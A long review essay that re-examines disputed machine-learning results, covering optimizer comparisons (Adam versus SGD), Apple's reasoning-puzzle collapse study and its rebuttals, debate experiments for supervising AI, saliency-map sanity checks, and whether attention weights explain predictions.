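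The result on the constructed dataset has the same weakness, because Wilson and colleagues left ε out of that analysis. With a large enough ε, Adam would behave like momentum there too.

The 2017 finding was therefore true but narrower than claimed. Wilson and colleagues correctly measured adaptive methods with most settings at their defaults, but their result does not support a verdict on adaptive methods in general. It was still worth knowing, because Choi and colleagues themselves say that leaving ε at its default was extremely common, so many people were using the version that performed worse.

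### Batch size, and what tuning cannot settle

Choi and colleagues warned that they had not varied the batch size. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, did so for language models, where Adam usually has a clear lead, and found that well-tuned SGD with momentum can perform about as well as Adam when batches are small. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, extended the comparison to images, genomes and molecules. In most settings SGD was ahead at small batch sizes and Adam at large ones, and the crossover point depended on the data and the network. Changing only the architecture could also reverse the ranking. On one image classifier, SGD reached a training loss of 5.337 and Adam 6.133, but after three changes to the network's design, Adam reached 6.071 and SGD 6.791.

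SGD's wins are odd because, by the inclusion argument, a fully tuned Adam cannot lose to SGD. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and a single momentum value that Adam's two averages shared, but their search grids include no values for ε, the same omission that decided the earlier dispute. Either a much larger ε would close the gap, or the settings that close it are too hard to find in practice at small batch sizes. Choi and colleagues strongly suspected that inclusion would hold at any batch size, and a rerun with ε in the search would test that. The result would have little bearing on the 2017 claim, though, because Zhang and colleagues mainly studied training loss and Wilson and colleagues were interested in generalization.

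Some optimizer rankings change with batch size even after extensive tuning. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, retuned five optimizers separately at every batch size on a language-model benchmark. The optimizer SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million it came third, behind Shampoo. *OmniOpt* (2026), a survey and benchmark, adds the tuning budget, model size, training duration and point of evaluation to the choices that can change the ranking.

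Weak tuning can also produce false positives if the poorly tuned method is the baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested a training recipe that many papers had used as their baseline for AdamW, a common version of Adam. Tuning only the recipe's learning rate made training up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as those claimed for many new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no new optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

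A comparison of two optimizers can be unfair even when both use identical settings. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay (a setting that shrinks parameters during training) was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a more reasonable protocol, in which each optimizer gets the same number of search trials on a given task and the search includes the settings specific to that optimizer.

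### Apple's puzzles and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025) reported a more dramatic failure. The Apple researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The model had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

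Each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

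Lawsen (2025) answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which the AI model Claude Opus wrote. The strongest objection concerns River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and scored them as failures. Lawsen also said that the models had correctly recognized these puzzles as unsolvable, but provided no model outputs as evidence.

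The revised version of the Apple paper keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The reply to critics attributes the change to a shift in "puzzle dynamics", which is an odd description because the removed puzzles have no solution. The reply also notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. That is a fair defence of the remaining result, but the curve beyond five pairs was wrong.

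Lawsen's objection about output length is much weaker. At about 10 tokens (word fragments) per move, a full solution takes roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. That is 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for twelve, and the models could write 64,000. In an earlier draft, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that a model must repeat the whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning. After readers pointed out that models do not do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation, conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit, and proposed instead that models choose to stop early. As evidence, the comment cites an output in which a model wrote that it would not list the rest.

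Models probably do cut answers short deliberately sometimes, but that explains the errors poorly. An answer cut short deliberately should be correct up to the point where it stops. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials to be statistically reliable. This changes the estimand from whether a model can carry out thousands of steps without error to whether it can state the method. Shojaee and colleagues object that the standard program is probably in the training data, so writing it out proves little about understanding. The objection is reasonable, but if a model can state the correct method and still fails to list the moves, the failure lies at least partly in execution,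 which limits their own conclusion.

### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each size. To rule out output length as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position where the last one ended. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth indefinitely.

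The result reversed in River Crossing when only solvable cases were used. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

The puzzle with 100 pairs is long but easy, because a boat for four can repeatedly take two pairs across and bring one pair back. This finishes the job in 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent, so the puzzle's one difficult rule never matters. The success still shows that a model can list nearly 200 correct moves, so length is unlikely to explain failures on puzzles that need 11. Planning under a tight constraint seems to be the harder part. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little difficulty with two and three pairs and a boat for two, the sizes at which the models in the Apple study had begun to fail, so those early failures were partly specific to the models tested.

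Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the Hanoi collapse that does not involve a failure of reasoning. At each step of a long repetitive task, the model has to pick out a few relevant tokens from a long context of similar ones. They propose that it does this slightly imprecisely, that the imprecision accumulates with the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

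$$a(c) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{r\,c^{2}}\right)$$

where c is the length of the task. The table below compares this formula with a simpler assumption, that the model has an independent 1% chance of a slip at each move. The numbers are invented for illustration, with c set to the number of moves and r to 1/255².

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with independent 1% slips | Accuracy with accumulating error |
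|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 98% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 63% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 22% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 6% |

If slips were independent, they would already cause many failures at five disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the Apple study, was almost perfect there. Accumulating error produces a plateau and then a steep drop, which looks like a collapse even though nothing special happens at eight disks. The drop is steep partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

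Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. They found good agreement in most cases, some systematic deviations, and one complete failure, which they traced to additional effects. A good fit with two adjustable parameters does not prove the mechanism, but the mechanism is consistent with one of Apple's own checks. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed after the researchers switched off the random sampling of words, and imprecise attention would persist without sampling. The formula only describes accuracy, so it doesn't explain why the amount of reasoning drops near the collapse.

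Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, so their results, like those of the earlier studies, describe models from 2025. The point of collapse should not be assumed to hold for 2026 models. If the formula is right, the noise rate r has to fall to a quarter of its value before a model can handle twice the length, which in Tower of Hanoi means only one more disk. A much better model could therefore look only slightly better on this puzzle. *LEAD* (2026) describes a more informative test. The prompt supplies the optimal strategy, and the model has to write both its move and the resulting position, which makes it possible to distinguish a wrong choice of move from a mistake in tracking the disks.

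The original claim about River Crossing with six or more pairs was wrong. The Hanoi collapse was real for models of that generation and persisted after a change of model and a change of answer format. However, the test measured error-free execution over hundreds of steps, so the collapse does not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

### Debate and its control conditions

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two debaters argue for competing answers before a less informed judge, and each is meant to expose the other's false claims.

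Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, took a first step towards this with human writers. People who knew a long passage wrote a convincing argument for a correct or an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question. Judges who had not read the whole passage then saw one argument for each side and chose between the answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, but excerpts that people had selected from the passage did. Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, much the same group added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without arguments as with them, and the researchers concluded that debate was not a helpful format for such questions.

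Michael and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, also with human debaters and hard reading questions. Their judges saw only the parts of the passage that the debaters chose to quote. They also used a different control, "consultancy", in which a judge hears from a single expert who argues for the correct answer only half of the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

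Debate can beat consultancy without being better than giving judges no arguments at all. Suppose judges would be right 70% of the time on their own. If they are still right 70% of the time after a debate, but only 60% of the time after hearing a consultant who is often wrong, debate beats consultancy by ten points without improving their accuracy. The 2022 null result and the 2023 success would then both be correct. This worry becomes more serious as the experts improve, because Michael and colleagues found that more skilled debaters made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Part of debate's growing advantage therefore came from judges doing worse in consultancies.

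*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) challenges the 2022 result more directly because it included a control in which judges had no help. Language models debated over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the passage. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% unaided. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Both gains are 28 points, which is far too large to attribute to a poor control.

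| Study | Rounds of argument | What the judge had of the passage | Control | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, first study | One | Not the full passage | No arguments | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, second study | Two | Not the full passage | No arguments | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues | Several | Only quotations that debaters revealed | One expert, right half of the time | 84% against 74% |
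| Khan and colleagues | Three | Only quotations, with software checks | No help; also one expert | 88% against 60% unaided (human judges) |

There is little evidence that the number of rounds determined whether studies found a benefit from debate. Parrish and colleagues got a null result with both one round and two. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate and found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. In the consultancy control, however, more skilled consultants made judges more accurate with one turn, a trend that was absent with two. The length of the exchange can therefore alter the measured advantage of debate by changing how the control performs. These results don't rule out a benefit from much longer exchanges.

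Whether judges can read the passage and trust the quotations seems to matter more. In the first null study, judges benefited from the selected excerpts but not from the arguments. Judges who cannot see the text have the most to gain from reliable excerpts, and two opponents with different aims will tend to reveal different ones. This is an inference, because the studies also differ in their debaters, the debaters' skill and the questions used.

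*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) provides some support for it. The study used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate did better on reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information. Debate therefore beat both controls on the reading tasks, while on some of the other tasks its advantage depended on the control.

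Arnesen and colleagues added a control that separates the effect of debate from the effect of hearing both sides. In "double consultancy", the judge reads arguments for opposite answers from two separately trained consultants. With a single turn, the judge sees the same format as in a debate. Models trained to debate still led to more accurate judgments, so the training itself seems to have made their arguments more useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also favours debate when a weak judge has to reward a stronger model. The usefulness of those rewards is another estimand, since a judge can give useful rewards on average while often being wrong about single questions.

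The null results of 2022 were probably correct for short arguments written by people, and nobody has shown an error in them. They do not establish the broader claim that debate does not help with reading questions, and the later result with an unaided control contradicts that claim. The comparison with consultancy does not contradict the null results, because it tests whether two opposed experts are better than one unreliable expert.

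## Saliency maps and the randomization test

One of the best-known negative results in interpretability concerns saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered for a network's output. A 2018 study found that one popular method for making them produced almost the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Later researchers repeated the test with other tasks, similarity measures and ways of randomizing, and the method passed under some of these choices.

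### Gradients and guided backpropagation

An image classifier gives each possible class a score. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one class's score S with respect to the image x:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The value at each pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. These maps tend to look noisy. Guided backpropagation gives cleaner ones by altering the gradient computation at the network's ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The computation runs backwards from the score. If R is the gradient that arrives at a unit from the layer above, and f is the unit's output, the two methods pass back

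$$\text{Gradient:}\quad R\cdot \mathbf{1}[f>0] \qquad\qquad \text{Guided:}\quad R\cdot \mathbf{1}[f>0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[R>0]$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation therefore ignores units that push the score down.

For example, take a network with two input pixels and the score S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁), and set both pixels to 1. Raising x₁ increases both terms equally, so the score doesn't change and the gradient for x₁ is 0. The gradient for x₂ is 1. Guided backpropagation drops the second ReLU because the gradient arriving there is −1, so it gives both pixels a value of 1 and marks x₁ even though x₁ makes no difference to the score.

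### Random weights and shuffled labels

Chaszczewicz recounts that researchers had mostly judged saliency methods by how good the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests based on the idea that a map of what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed.

In the weight test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the maps for the same image before and after. The randomization usually started at the layer nearest the output and continued down until the whole network was random. In the label test, the paper trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images.

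They ran the weight test on a large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and both tests on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). They compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- signed rank correlation, which is high if the two maps put the pixels in the same order;
- absolute rank correlation, which does the same but ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class;
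- SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches;
- HOG similarity, which compares the directions of edges.

The plain gradient changed in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a coarse map that weights the features in the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation hardly changed in the weight test, no matter how much of the network was random. Neither did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, and its guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable whether its weights were trained or fully random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such methods to an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a model, and concluded that these methods cannot help someone debug a network.

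For two other methods, the test result already depended on the similarity measure. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients does something similar with gradients averaged along a path from a blank image to the real one. After randomization, both kinds of map still looked like the original, and their absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity with it stayed high. Signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The reason is easiest to see with MNIST, where the background pixels are zero and stay zero when multiplied by any gradient. The outline of the digit therefore survives even if the gradients are pure noise, but the signs inside the outline become random.

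The methods do not divide cleanly into those that pass and those that fail. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation were among the methods whose maps changed least as measured by SSIM. In the label test, guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, although they still marked most of the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues hoped their work would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". But they also gave a verdict in the abstract, writing that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still listed guided backpropagation's failure as a property of the method.

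### When a random network highlights the right object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the task could have produced this failure. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the trained network's map should highlight the digit. A random network of a suitable design already responds to shapes, so its map may highlight the digit too. The maps would then match even if the saliency method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld suspected the same of ImageNet, where the photographs often show one centred object.

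They expressed this in the language of causal inference. The task T determines both which images appear and what the trained network learns, and the map depends on the image and the network. Write E(x; M) for the map of image x and network M, M_t for a network trained on task t, and M′ for a random network. The effect of training on the map is then

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

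This is the average difference between the trained and the random network's maps across every task in which this image could appear, with more weight on the tasks the image more probably came from. The 2018 test is the special case in which all the tasks are ordinary.

Yona and Greenfeld added an altered MNIST task in which they deleted half of the digit in half of the images on average, and the network had to tell damaged images from intact ones. If the ordinary and altered tasks are equally likely, an intact digit is twice as likely to come from the ordinary task, where every digit is intact, as from the altered one, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The difference for guided backpropagation is about zero on the ordinary task but clearly visible on the altered task, so Λ is about a third of the difference on the altered task.

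The problem is closer to a choice of estimand than to confounding, which is how they describe it. The experimenter decides whether to use trained or random weights, so the task affects only how much that decision matters. Their criterion is also much easier to meet than the original one, because a single task on which the map changes is enough to make Λ nonzero, unless differences cancel out. A method could pass even if it depended on the model only in rare cases.

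Two further experiments are more persuasive because they show which part of the image the map should mark:

- In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, each to 99% accuracy.
- In the other, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, one from a group of five relevant classes (such as espresso) and one from a group of five irrelevant classes (such as baboon). The network had to name the relevant object, wherever it appeared, and reached about 77% accuracy.

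In the examples shown, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the answer. In the example with the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's map marked both. An edge detector would have marked both, so guided backpropagation cannot be just an edge detector.

The evidence is limited, however, because Yona and Greenfeld tested only two saliency methods and relied on judging example images by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. They also studied only the weight test, though their objection seems to apply to the label test on MNIST too, since the digit is still the only thing in the image that a network can use to memorize random labels. They conclude only that if both methods pass once the task is suitable, the test may be too weak to rank saliency methods, and it gives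 no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

The test's result depends on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the weight test on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed, with higher scores meaning greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. The scores differ partly because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation reduces to the plain gradient there and is hardly the same method that scored 1 on Faster R-CNN.

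### Signs, noise and the order of the layers

Even with a fixed task and network, an analyst has to decide how to compare two maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points to work by Sundararajan and Taly in which integrated gradients passes the randomization test when the analyst keeps the signs and fails when the analyst takes absolute values. Both choices are defensible. Comparing absolute values tests whether the map would look different to a user who sees only how important each pixel is, while comparing signed values tests whether the evidence it shows for and against the class has changed.

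Normalization can also affect the comparison. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each map to a fixed range, so one extreme pixel can push all the others towards zero. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues instead followed Binder and colleagues and divided each map by the square root of its mean squared value.

A more serious problem is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM multiplies two factors, one of which is

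$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two unrelated patterns of noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the SSIM. A "saliency method" that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps them pass.

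Hedström and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by averaging each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing. The similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that this averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

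They also proposed a test that does not compare the two maps directly. It measures how much the entropy of the map's values, ξ, rises when the network becomes fully random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here e is the map for the trained network and ê is the map for the random one. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, which reverses the 2018 ranking. This rebuttal is weaker than it looks, because entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, not where. If randomization moved a highlight from one corner of the image to the opposite corner, q would be zero. The measure also falls short of its designers' own standard, since in some settings purely random maps ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

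The last choice is which layers to randomize first. Starting at the output leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and Binder and colleagues show that these layers still shape the result. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer on top can make the output depend on it, so a correct map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. By their formula, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more after randomization. And in networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomizing an inner layer may barely alter the output, in which case an unchanged map is correct.

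Hedström and colleagues compared the two randomization orders on ImageNet. When they started from the input side, every method looked more sensitive and the gaps between methods narrowed. Even guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected, changed clearly. But the ranking of the methods stayed nearly the same, so layer order explains why guided backpropagation seemed insensitive to the weights but not why it ranked below the gradient. In both orders, accuracy dropped to chance as soon as one layer was randomized. A map that stays the same after this may correctly show which pixels drive the now meaningless output, but it gives no information about why the trained network was accurate.

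Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the patches each map rated highest and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. This shows that its maps find pixels that matter, at least on photographs like those in ImageNet. An edge detector might do fairly well on this test too, because blurring the outline of the only object in a picture should hurt any classifier.

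### How researchers use the test now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly run the weight test as a routine check on a new saliency method, but they still run it in different ways. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) illustrates the 2018 cascade with a single photograph of a sea lion. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes layers from the top, from the bottom, and one at a time. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) re-initializes ten randomly chosen layers.

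Some of these papers adopted the criticisms only in part. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the work by Binder and colleagues, but takes absolute values and randomizes from the top, although it reports the result only once all convolutional and linear layers are random. Its results show how much the remaining choice of measure matters. A value of 0 means that the map changed completely:

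| Method | Absolute rank correlation, VGG-16 | HOG similarity, VGG-16 | Absolute rank correlation, ViT-B/16 | HOG similarity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | 0.131 | 0.867 |
| The paper's own method, basic version | 0.299 | 0.535 | 0.454 | 0.469 |

KernelSHAP divides the image into regions and estimates how much each contributes to the output. It looks more sensitive to the weights than integrated gradients when measured by rank correlation, but far less sensitive when measured by HOG similarity. The regions follow edges in the image, so their outlines stay the same even when the values inside them change. On a third network, ResNet-50, KernelSHAP's map became uniform after randomization, and the paper assigned it a similarity of 0 by convention.

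With random weights, the paper's own method kept the highest rank correlation of any method on ViT-B/16, which counts against it. The paper therefore also compares the routes by which the method traces the output back through the network, and these do change when the weights are random. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't make the map suitable for debugging, since the user sees only the map.

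*Hidden Monotonicity* (January 2026) randomized the last three layers of a network and compared the saliency maps from before and after. For SplitLRP, one of the paper's new methods, the rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, but the SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. A researcher who reported only SSIM could have said that SplitLRP passed the test, but the paper describes the method as fairly insensitive to the randomization.

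*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar conflict: the maps from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but they shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, close to the 10% or so expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading here because the maps are smooth and have no negative values. For example, maps with the values (2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 6/7, or 0.86, even though the largest value has moved from the first patch to the last.

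Researchers have examined the task less than the similarity measure. Randomization tests are mostly run on whatever images a paper already uses, such as ImageNet photographs or pictures of pets. Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies to a failure on such images just as it did to the 2018 results.

### What remains of the 2018 verdict

The critics, including Yona and Greenfeld as well as Binder and colleagues, all accept the test's principle that a map that doesn't depend on the model cannot explain it. The original measurements also stand. On ordinary photographs with one main object, guided backpropagation gives very similar maps for trained and randomized networks, at least when the randomization starts at the output. Someone looking at such a map could not tell whether the network had learned anything, which limits its use for debugging.

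The claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model was too broad, because a map independent of the model could not have marked the espresso and left out the baboon. The preference for plain gradients over guided backpropagation is also poorly supported, because it relies partly on measures that reward noise, and other reasonable tests reverse it. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to decide whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

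Even a yes-or-no test needs a threshold, and these studies did not fix one in advance. Hedström and colleagues counted any change as a pass, and by that standard every method they tested passed, including guided backpropagation. To show convincingly that a method fails, a study would need something like an equivalence test, with the margin set by how similar two maps must be to count as practically the same. It would also need a task like the paired photographs, where a correct map should differ from a random network's map.

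## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Many text classifiers use attention, which means they give each word a weight and base the prediction on the weighted sum. Unlike a saliency map, which requires an extra computation, these weights are already computed as part of the prediction. Researchers often displayed them as heatmaps and treated the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that the weights largely fail to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*, using much of the same data and code.

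### Attention in a recurrent classifier

The dispute began with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Most of the classifiers used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads in both directions and produces a hidden state h_t for each word t. This list of numbers can carry information about the whole text, not just about word t. A small attention module scores each hidden state and turns the scores into positive weights α_t that sum to 1. For a yes-or-no task, the predicted probability is

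$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta\cdot h_t$$

where θ is a learned vector and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model therefore averages one number s_t per word, and word t's hidden state contributes α_t s_t. A large weight on a hidden state with s_t = 0 adds nothing to the sum.

### The case against attention

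Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this on seven yes-or-no classification tasks, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

To check agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient (with the attention weights held fixed), and by "leave-one-out", which is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The ranges below cover the separate averages for each class:

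| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging model processes each word separately, so its hidden states contain nothing about neighbouring words. Its much higher correlations suggest that the problem lies mainly in the BiLSTM, which mixes information between words before attention is applied. Jain and Wallace say this too, although their title does not mention it. They also acknowledge that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise, which could lower τ. But the same noise affects gradient and leave-one-out rankings,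 and on average these correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention. They admit that how high τ should be is subjective.

For the other experiment, they kept the trained model's hidden states and replaced only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They then searched for the weights α′ that differed most from the original α while moving the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

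$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\alpha') = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\alpha\,\|\,\bar\alpha)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\alpha'\,\|\,\bar\alpha), \qquad \bar\alpha=\tfrac12(\alpha+\alpha')$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search came close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the altered ones "was", yet the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as having diabetes, probably because a few words in those records are decisive.

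The formula for ŷ shows why such weights are easy to find. Suppose a text has three words, with s_t values of −5, −4.6 and −4.4. Any weights give an average between −5 and −4.4, so the prediction stays between 0.007 and 0.012. All the attention could move from one word to another without exceeding the 0.01 limit. A BiLSTM can easily produce such similar values by copying the information in "waste" into the hidden states around it.

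### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiment convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a module trained jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this module and picked new weights separately for every text, so they had not shown that any single model could produce all of those weights. IMDB reviews average 179 words, which leaves a great deal of freedom to find weights that give the same prediction.

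Their own tests covered six of the classification tasks. They first replaced the learned weights with uniform ones, on the grounds that a task on which attention is unnecessary cannot show whether attention explains anything. The table reports F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, for this and two of the later tests:

| Task | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, uniform attention | BiLSTM, trained adversary | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
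|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST (short film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

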